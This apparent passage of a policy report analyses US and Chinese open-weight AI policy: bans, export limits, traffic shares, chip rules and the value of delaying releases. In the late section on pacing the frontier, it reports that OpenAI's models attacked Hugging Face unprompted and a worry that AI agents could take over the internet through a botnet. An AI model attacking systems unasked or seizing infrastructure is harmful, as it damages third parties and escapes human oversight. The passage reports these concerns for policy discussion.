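American technology companies have mostly opposed restrictions. On 22 July 2026, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies wrote that a ban would be a "tax on intelligence". They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded said they used open-weight models in their products. The survey covered Y Combinator's network, and the figure includes open models from any country, so it does not show how many start-ups depend on Chinese ones.

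Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies signed a letter that defended open models as a source of competition. Just Security reports that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined the start-ups' appeal. Many signatories have an obvious interest in open models, because Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware that runs them and cloud companies rent it out. OpenAI's support is more surprising, because the company competes with Chinese developers and has accused DeepSeek of free-riding on its work.

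The companies did not ask for complete freedom. They called for continued access "with proportionate safeguards", which leaves room for some form of testing.

Anthropic did not sign. It says it opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models but wants the government to stop companies in authoritarian states from distilling American models. It also supports safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. MacCarthy welcomes the tests but sees the rest as an indirect way to eliminate Anthropic's main open-source competitors. Anthropic would gain if Chinese models disappeared from the market, but the tests it supports would also apply to Claude, and it has published evidence of large-scale distillation by several of the Chinese companies.

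The Atlantic Council article opposes a ban and urges the government to "focus on conduct, not code". It recommends prosecuting fraud and the theft of trade secrets, restricting banned organisations' access to chips, and letting agencies choose American models for their own use. These measures would not restrict companies like Airbnb. But even if American courts could punish a developer for fraud, that would not make its model safer for the people who run it.

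Uren thinks the House report is vague about the specific risks of Chinese models and that its most useful proposal is a national programme to develop American open-weight models. The programme would offer developers public computing power and lawful access to leading American models for training. Companies told the committees that they chose Chinese models for performance, cost and flexibility, so a good American alternative could reduce the use of Chinese models without a ban. The alternative would take time to build, and nobody has said how much it would cost.

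The Trump administration has tried to support open models while opposing the Chinese companies that make the best ones. A source told Axios that officials were using purchasing rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure to build something "slower and more durable" than a ban. The easiest next step would be to extend the DeepSeek order to Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, because the 2018 act already provides the procedure and federal agencies have to comply. An ICTS rule for cloud companies would affect far more people, and the administration would have to impose it over objections from Nvidia, Microsoft and much of Silicon Valley.

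## How do Chinese and US policies strengthen or undercut each other?

US restrictions on American models make Chinese ones more attractive, though the effect in June 2026 was probably small. A US ban on Chinese models would not stop people in other countries from downloading them, but strict Chinese export limits would cut off new weights for everyone outside China. American open-weight models could replace Chinese ones for many customers, but publishing them would also help Chinese developers. Trump and Xi have met three times since May 2026 and agreed to talk about AI risks, but they do not appear to have settled anything on chips or model exports.

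### Did the June directive help Chinese developers?

The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone. Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 to subscribers the next day and published the weights on 16 June. A day after Z.ai's launch, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its own new model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that all three launches were responses to the directive.

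Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 almost ready when the directive was issued, because training a model that size takes weeks or months. At most, the directive affected the launch date and the advertising. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* notes that developers rarely launch a model on a Saturday and suggests that Z.ai saw a chance for easy publicity. But it connects the timing to a different complaint about Anthropic, that it had added hidden safeguards that affected AI researchers.

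Z.ai's own words are better evidence that it was responding to the directive. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Z.ai announced it believed in "a different path" at a time when frontier models could suddenly become unavailable. *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (The Context, 2026) adds that Z.ai chose to make the announcement at 5:21, the time Anthropic had received the letter. Graylin and Rosenwasser offer no evidence about Rio beyond the date.

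*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article based on OpenRouter's traffic data, concludes that Z.ai took the share that Anthropic lost. The table uses the article's weekly figures and adds up the shares of the five Chinese developers (Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent), a total the article does not give.

| Week in 2026 | Anthropic | Z.ai | Four other Chinese developers | All five Chinese developers |
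|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 June | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 June | 17.7% | 4.7% | 62.5% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 June | 17.6% | 6.7% | 59.1% | 65.8% |

Z.ai clearly gained, but the Chinese developers' combined share fell slightly, so much of Z.ai's growth probably came at the expense of other Chinese companies. The zeros for Z.ai are also wrong. Its older model, GLM-5.1, was processing about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of all traffic, according to the article's daily figures.

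Those daily figures also suggest that a better model prompted customers to switch to Z.ai, since they didn't come as soon as they lost Fable. In the three days after the directive, GLM-5.1 processed 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, which was less than before. Two of those days were a weekend, but the third was a Monday. Traffic to Z.ai's models then jumped to 262 billion tokens on 16 June, the day the company published GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion the day after.

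GLM-5.2 would have attracted customers anyway. CAISI (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5 (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*). Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so few companies had built anything on it. Anthropic's customers could still use older models such as Opus 4.8.

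The rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter began well before the directive. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that Chinese open-weight developers already had more than half of the traffic it tracked by mid-April. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) dates most of the increase from March.

None of this rules out a smaller effect. Fable's absence gave programmers a reason to try GLM-5.2 in its first weeks, and some may have kept using it. Researchers could measure this by comparing GLM-5.2 use after Fable returned between American customers and customers outside the US, who have more reason to fear another cut-off. The OpenRouter figures do not separate the two groups.

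### Trust in American models

The directive may have hurt customers' trust more than it hurt Anthropic's sales in June. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, writes that the directive showed potential customers, especially in Europe, the danger of relying on American frontier models for anything essential. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Gordon that governments would reconsider which companies to work with on "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country itself controls.

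Chinese developers are only one alternative. Triolo also mentioned Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. The founder of Upstage, a South Korean start-up, called for his country to become as self-reliant as possible. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity, even though Washington could cut off an OpenAI model in the same way.

Companies have changed their spending less than these reactions might suggest. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that data from Ramp, which tracks business spending, showed "at least a minor shift" by American businesses towards Chinese models, though Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated. Chen and Soni's Reuters report from early July quotes the analyst Poe Zhao, who expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that a company would send some of its requests to a Chinese model and keep its American supplier for the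 rest. Start-ups and smaller companies were moving faster than large ones, and Chinese models had gained most in developing countries and countries close to Beijing.

Investors expected more, and Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the directive. A week later the company was worth more than HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion). But investors were also reacting to a very good new model.

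The episode also shows how one US policy can weaken another. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but it says it trained the GLM-5 family entirely on Huawei's chips, according to Tom's Hardware. By June 2026, a company that Washington had tried to hold back could therefore offer customers a substitute for the model that Washington had switched off.

The threat of a US import ban works in the opposite direction. Kahn notes that American companies hesitate to adopt Chinese models partly because the government might ban them. The June directive gave customers everywhere a reason to look for alternatives, but the threat of a ban discourages mainly Americans from choosing Chinese ones. Together, the two policies are likely to move more business to Chinese developers outside the US than inside it.

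### A US import ban and Chinese export limits

The table compares the four possible combinations of a US import ban and Chinese export limits. It assumes strict versions of both, in which the US would prohibit Americans from using Chinese APIs or obtaining new Chinese weights, and China would refuse permission to publish or transfer the weights of its most advanced new models. China's current draft is much milder, since MOFCOM has promised almost automatic approval for publishing weights. If officials keep that promise, the third row would look like the first, and the fourth like the second.

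| US import ban? | Chinese export limits? | US users | Users elsewhere | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | New weights and APIs | New weights and APIs | Can publish and sell everywhere |
| Yes | No | Existing private copies, if the ban allows them | New weights and APIs, though perhaps not from American cloud companies | Lose US revenue but keep their users elsewhere |
| No | Yes | APIs and weights already published | APIs and weights already published | Keep API sales but lose customers who need private copies of new models |
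| Yes | Yes | Existing private copies, if the ban allows them | APIs and weights already published | Can sell API access outside the US |

For American users, a US ban is stricter than Chinese limits on releasing weights, because the Chinese limits alone would still let them use the newest models through an API. If China imposed those limits and the US did nothing, some American companies that now run Qwen privately might start sending their customers' data to Alibaba.

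A US ban and Chinese limits on releasing weights would also reinforce each other. The ban alone would be easy to evade while the weights remained public, but the Chinese limits would keep the weights of new models from being published. Washington would then have less need to ban weights and more reason to concentrate on APIs.

### What happens to third countries

A US ban would barely affect users in other countries at first. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Singapore's national AI model and K2-Think, from the United Arab Emirates, both build on Qwen. Their developers could keep using new versions of Qwen.

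A broad US ban on Chinese models could still affect businesses in other countries. If it covered American companies' foreign data centres, a business in India that rents Qwen from an American cloud company would have to find another host. If it also covered products made with Chinese models, a Singaporean software company might have to remove Qwen before selling to Americans.

Strict Chinese limits would hurt these countries more. A government that chose Qwen so that no one abroad could switch it off would have to use an API for the newest models, making it as dependent on Beijing as Fable's customers were on Washington. It could keep running its existing copy, but that copy would gradually fall behind newer models. National projects built on smaller models might not be affected, because the draft mainly covers the largest and highest-ranked models.

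Even the mild version of the controls could delay access. Shivam reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute expects the paperwork to slow or prevent deals between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies.

US chip controls make this worse for Chinese developers that want to serve foreign customers from their own data centres. Even if MOFCOM approved such exports automatically, the remote access rule might prevent a developer such as Moonshot from renting enough advanced chips abroad. Publishing the weights avoids the problem, because foreign companies can then run the model for their customers on their own chips. The US rule gives Chinese developers another reason to publish, as long as Beijing lets them. If Beijing stopped them, they would have to serve most foreign customers from China, where chips are scarce.

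This argument is based on how the rules work. There is little evidence yet because the US rule is only a few weeks old and the Chinese one is still a draft.

The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the draft as a warning that Beijing can cut off the supply of models, though it is not doing so (*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*). Even without a single refusal, that warning could lead cautious companies abroad to keep a second model ready, as the June directive did.

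### Could American open models replace Chinese ones?

The main American candidates are OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron, Amazon's Ergo and Meta's Muse Spark Open. American open models have been well behind so far. The House committees' November report ranked the best of them tenth, but that ranking is too old to include Ergo.

More programmers also build on Chinese models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, and that Qwen alone has more than 200,000 derivatives. Many programmers therefore already know how to adapt Qwen, and an American replacement would have to be good enough to justify learning a new model.

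In March 2026, Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition, whose members share research, data, testing and computing power to build open frontier models. Members include the American companies Perplexity and Thinking Machines Lab, France's Mistral and India's Sarvam. Access to Nvidia's best chips gives the coalition an advantage over Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai. Its foreign members may also make the models more acceptable to governments that do not want to depend on Washington.

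Nvidia's interests only partly match the government's, though. It profits when people run open models from any developer on its chips, and it hosts Kimi K3 itself. If OpenAI or Anthropic published its best model, free copies would compete with the service it sells. Chinese companies gave up less by publishing theirs, because few foreigners were paying them.

The US government has mostly supported open models by leaving them alone. According to the think tank CEPA, the voluntary system for testing models before release covers only closed ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was reportedly considering ways to encourage American companies to publish models. The House committees' proposal would go further by giving developers public computing power.

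The testing exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds because a developer cannot withdraw an open model if someone finds a dangerous flaw after its release.

The main objection to promoting American open models is that it would spread dangerous capabilities further, since users can remove the safeguards from American weights too.

How much this matters depends on how good the American model is. If it only matches the best Chinese open model, criminals gain little because they can already download an equivalent. Many customers would still prefer the American model because it would carry less risk of a US ban and have no Chinese political slant. A model well ahead of every Chinese one would win more customers, but it would also give everyone, including criminals, a capability they could not previously download. The safest way to compete would be to match the best Chinese models without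 surpassing them, but companies are unlikely to want to stop there.

American open-weight models could also undercut US chip controls. Chinese developers could download a strong model and train it further, as many did with Meta's Llama, and so benefit from a training run on chips they are not allowed to buy. They could also distill the model on their own machines, where its developer could not close their accounts or hide the model's reasoning. This would undercut Anthropic's efforts against distillation. Both effects would be greater with more capable models.

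Just Security's article replies that restricting American open models would not slow China and would only send the rest of the world to Chinese ones. That is persuasive as long as Chinese companies keep publishing models about as good as the restricted American ones. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, sees possible Chinese export limits as an opportunity for American companies to win those customers. But if Beijing did stop publication, a new American open model would be the only way for most people to download that level of capability, and opponents of restrictions could no longer argue that people would get it from China anyway.

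### The leaders' meetings and the AI dialogue

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the Washington summit, officials discussed AI alongside trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. They also agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange by November (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

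In a speech in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). This could be the most useful part of the dialogue for open-weight models, because a shared test could reveal a problem before the developer releases the weights. A hotline might help the two governments respond to an attack, but neither could recall a model whose weights were already public.

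The US announced the remote access rule on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and China threatened countermeasures on 17 November. Yet the meeting was friendly, and China's official account did not mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety, while Trump said he opposed global rules that could hold AI back (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

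The clearest result on AI was the leaders' agreement, as Bessent described it afterwards, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement does not affect the publication of models. The scope and operation of the incident channel were still undecided, and it is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place separately from the leaders' meeting.

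### What each side could trade

Washington could offer chips in a negotiation, but the ones it has already approved seem to give it little leverage. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s. Graylin and Rosenwasser explain that Beijing discouraged its companies from buying them to create demand for Chinese chips. Chinese policy has therefore limited the supply of American chips to China after the US relaxed its own limits.

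Permission to rent newer chips abroad would be a more valuable offer, judging by the large advance payment that Moonshot accepted for its cancelled Indonesian cluster. BIS decides on these licences case by case, so the administration could approve more without changing the rule or asking Congress. It could also keep DeepSeek off the Entity List.

Trump has ruled out sharing the most advanced American technology. After the September summit, he said the US was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Most published estimates of the lead are smaller, so he may also overestimate how much there is to protect.

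Beijing's best offer is to export more rare earths. It restricted those exports in 2025 in response to US tariffs, and the White House said in September that it was still trying to restore shipments to appropriate levels. Chinese officials could also promise to act against distillation, but Washington would have difficulty checking whether companies had stopped.

Open-weight models are a poor tool for retaliation against one country. Beijing could deny the US the next Kimi model only by withholding the weights from everyone, including the developing countries where it hopes Chinese technology will become standard.

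Fear of retaliation already seems to influence US enforcement. When reporters asked why the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China (The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Trump was guessing at a colleague's motives, but his explanation fits the decision to hold off on listing DeepSeek. However, the administration issued the remote access rule on the day Trump left for Asia, so it does not always put relations with China first.

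The US and Chinese leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and data centres already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February to get a licence. The two governments will therefore be negotiating over tariffs and rare earths while BIS decides which Chinese companies can keep renting that computing power.

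## What would be gained by delaying the next open-weight models?

A delay would give people more time to fix software flaws before criminals can download a model that exploits them. A few extra months would do little for biological defences, which take years to build. A delay would let American AI companies slow down safely only if Chinese developers took longer to build good models, not just to publish them. In November 2026, Reuters reported that Z.ai was late with its next flagship model and that Moonshot might be too, though it is hard to tell how much US policy has contributed.

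### The reported delays

Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites two unnamed people for this. One of them said American companies' safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai had hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the same person thought the remote access rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

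Moonshot has released a major model every six months since July 2025, so Kimi K4 would normally arrive in January 2027. A person who knows Moonshot's operations told Reuters that K4 might not come until mid-2027. Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers. If it loses all its overseas computing power, it expects major releases to be 12 months or more apart. The same person said capacity in China could not replace what was lost.

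People close to a company that is behind schedule may prefer to blame the U.S. government for the delay. The 12-month interval is also a worst case, because the rule still allows smaller rentals and BIS can license larger ones.

The remote access rule took effect on 19 November, so it is unlikely to explain why Z.ai missed a November release. Distillation safeguards are a more likely cause, but GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of Z.ai's previous models, and an increase that large can cause delays by itself. If Z.ai is still training on Huawei's chips, the rule should affect it less than Reuters' source suggests.

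Chip controls and distillation safeguards also strengthen each other's effects. A developer that gets fewer useful answers from Claude needs more reinforcement learning, which takes more chips. The Business Times reports that Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe, where the rule's threshold still applies. It also reports that Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to copy. Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from distillation.

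### A simple model of the lag

Suppose an open-weight model is *g* months behind the closed frontier when it comes out, and the next one follows *T* months later. The published model stays the same while the frontier moves on. If the frontier advances steadily, the lag after *t* months is *g* + *t*. It reaches *g* + *T* just before the next release, and its average over the whole interval is

*g* + *T*/2.

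With *g* = 4, a six-month interval gives an average lag of 7 months and a maximum of 10. Doubling the interval to 12 months raises the average to 10 and the maximum to 16.

This assumes that the next model is also four months behind when it comes out, so a developer that takes twice as long must make twice as much progress. A company short of chips may not manage that. If the new model adds *p* months of frontier progress to the old one, its lag on release is

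*g* + *T* − *p*.

If Kimi K4 took 12 months but brought only six months' worth of progress, it would be 10 months behind at release (4 + 12 − 6).

Users can also choose a model from another developer. The table compares one developer with three equally good ones that take turns releasing models at even intervals, with *g* = 4 throughout.

| Developers and release intervals | Average lag in months | Greatest lag in months |
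|---|---|---|
| One, every 6 months | 7 | 10 |
| One, every 12 months | 10 | 16 |
| Three, each every 6 months | 5 | 6 |
| Three, one of which slows to 12 months | 5.3 | 8 |
| Three, all of which slow to 12 months | 6 | 8 |

A slowdown at one of the three developers adds only about ten days to the average lag. A slowdown at all three adds one month, whereas a slowdown adds three months when there is only one developer.

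In practice, developers are not equally good, so delaying the strongest one would matter more than the table suggests. Chip controls and distillation safeguards can also slow several Chinese companies at once. But developers can shorten the wait with smaller upgrades. Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro three months after K3, and Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in late November while GLM-5.5 was still unfinished. Z.ai says GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models three or four times its size.

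### What a month is worth

The faster closed models improve, the more capability each month of lag in open-weight models represents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI progress in cybersecurity by the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long those tasks take human experts. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with 8 months in its earlier estimate, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

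If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every *d* months, a closed model can handle tasks 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup> times as long as an open model *L* months behind can. Increasing the lag from 7 months to 10 raises this ratio from 1.8 to 2.4 if the doubling time is 8 months, and from 2.8 to 4.4 if it is 4.7 months. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, but it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster one.

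But faster progress does not give defenders more time. An engineer who needs three months to replace a vulnerable system still needs three months, and may have more vulnerabilities to deal with.

### Time to fix software

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to find and fix weaknesses before models with similar skills become available without the same safeguards. AISI found that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A three-month delay would roughly restore the time defenders have lost.

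In the simple model, the extra time would also be unevenly distributed. With *g* = 4, an ability that appears in a closed model takes 4 to 10 months to reach an open one if open models are released every six months, and 4 to 16 months if they are released every 12. The minimum is 4 months either way, so defenders could not count on extra time to prepare for any particular ability.

Organisations could use the delay to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early access to its cybersecurity models for this purpose, The Next Web reports. Once a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and every affected organisation has to install it. A well-run cloud company may do this within days, but a factory with old equipment may take much longer or never do it.

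Organisations outside such programmes could lose from a delay. In a July letter quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, more than 70 companies argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at the company supports their argument. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* adds that focusing on keeping models from attackers can distract from securing infrastructure, and leaves a few Silicon Valley companies with more power. These are good reasons to give more defenders early access to closed models, but weaker reasons to publish the weights immediately, since attackers would get them at the same time.

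AISI warns that releasing open weights creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A delay postpones that risk but does not remove it. Suppose Moonshot publishes K4 in July instead of January. If a hospital fixes the weaknesses in its systems in those six months, the delay may protect it permanently. If it does nothing, fewer people can attack it during those months, but in July criminals can use K4 to exploit the same weaknesses.

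### Biological defences

A delay of a few months would help much less against biological weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that sufficiently capable models might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He expects defences to take several years even in the best case, and gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

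If a defence takes three years to prepare and work starts when a closed model first shows the dangerous ability, an average lag of 7 months leaves a gap of 29 months. A 10-month lag still leaves 26. Governments could start earlier, but then most of the benefit would come from starting early. Amodei thinks the best protection is the pre-release safety testing that Anthropic supports. He says such testing would have to be global to work, so it would need Beijing's cooperation. He considers that possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

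### Room for American companies to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons: AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, which speeds up progress, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

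Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them. He now believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making models reliably act as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again rejected a complete pause but proposed legal limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

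He accepts that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. He therefore also wants tighter controls on chips and remote computing, and better protection against the theft of model weights. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he believes these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

Delaying publication alone would not widen the American lead, because Chinese developers would still have the unpublished models. Slower training could widen it, but the lead at its narrowest grows only if each new Chinese model is further behind when it comes out. If new models only come out less often, the lead in the simple model still shrinks to four months at each release, and a cautious American company would have to plan for that.

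If American companies take an extra year to reach a given capability and Chinese developers do not slow down, the US loses a year of its lead, which is more than most estimates of the current lead. Amodei's extra year or two therefore requires either a much larger lead or slower progress by Chinese developers.

### Would China slow down too?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, at least partly, because they benefit from following American companies. They can distill American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training data after the price has fallen. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise expects an American slowdown to leave Chinese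 companies with weaker models to learn from.

The estimate draws on work by IFP, the Washington think tank, which calculates that leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones. IFP estimates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months and that distillation gives back about half of it. If each doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months, one doubling is worth

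13 ÷ log<sub>2</sub>(16) = 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months.

American companies could then give up half their computing power and lose only about three months of their lead. The evidence behind these figures is thin, since IFP relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1. But the figures suggest a modest slowdown would not let China overtake the US. A year's slowdown would be much riskier, because it would use up nearly all the lead the US could have, even if Chinese developers learned nothing from American ones.

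American companies could also keep developing models at full speed but release them later. Chinese developers would have less to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or grow. The delay would give companies longer to test each model before release, but it would not reduce the dangers of models they were already using internally.

### How large a lead is enough?

Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI at GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that no lead ever feels large enough, because people keep finding other reasons to think China is about to catch up.

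Qian examines several of those reasons and finds most of them irrelevant to a temporary slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, for instance, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks. There has been no general exodus of researchers either. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation.

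Her objection is strong against Amodei's call to make the lead as large as possible, since that goal has no end point. But the present lead may still be too small for the slowdown he wants. A government could answer both concerns by deciding in advance how many months to slow down and how much of the lead to give up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei thinks and that the US could manage the risk of China pushing ahead.

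Widening the lead may also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Beijing dismissed Amodei's plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* criticises him for asking the US to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. It cites a mathematical model of a two-player race, in which a follower that sprints while the leader pauses will stop only when it becomes more worried about a catastrophe. Cutting its chip supply does not have that effect.

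President Trump opposes any slowdown and says that "whoever wins AI wins". If that remains US policy, American companies will probably use a wider lead to move further ahead, and safety researchers will get none of the extra time that Amodei wants for them.
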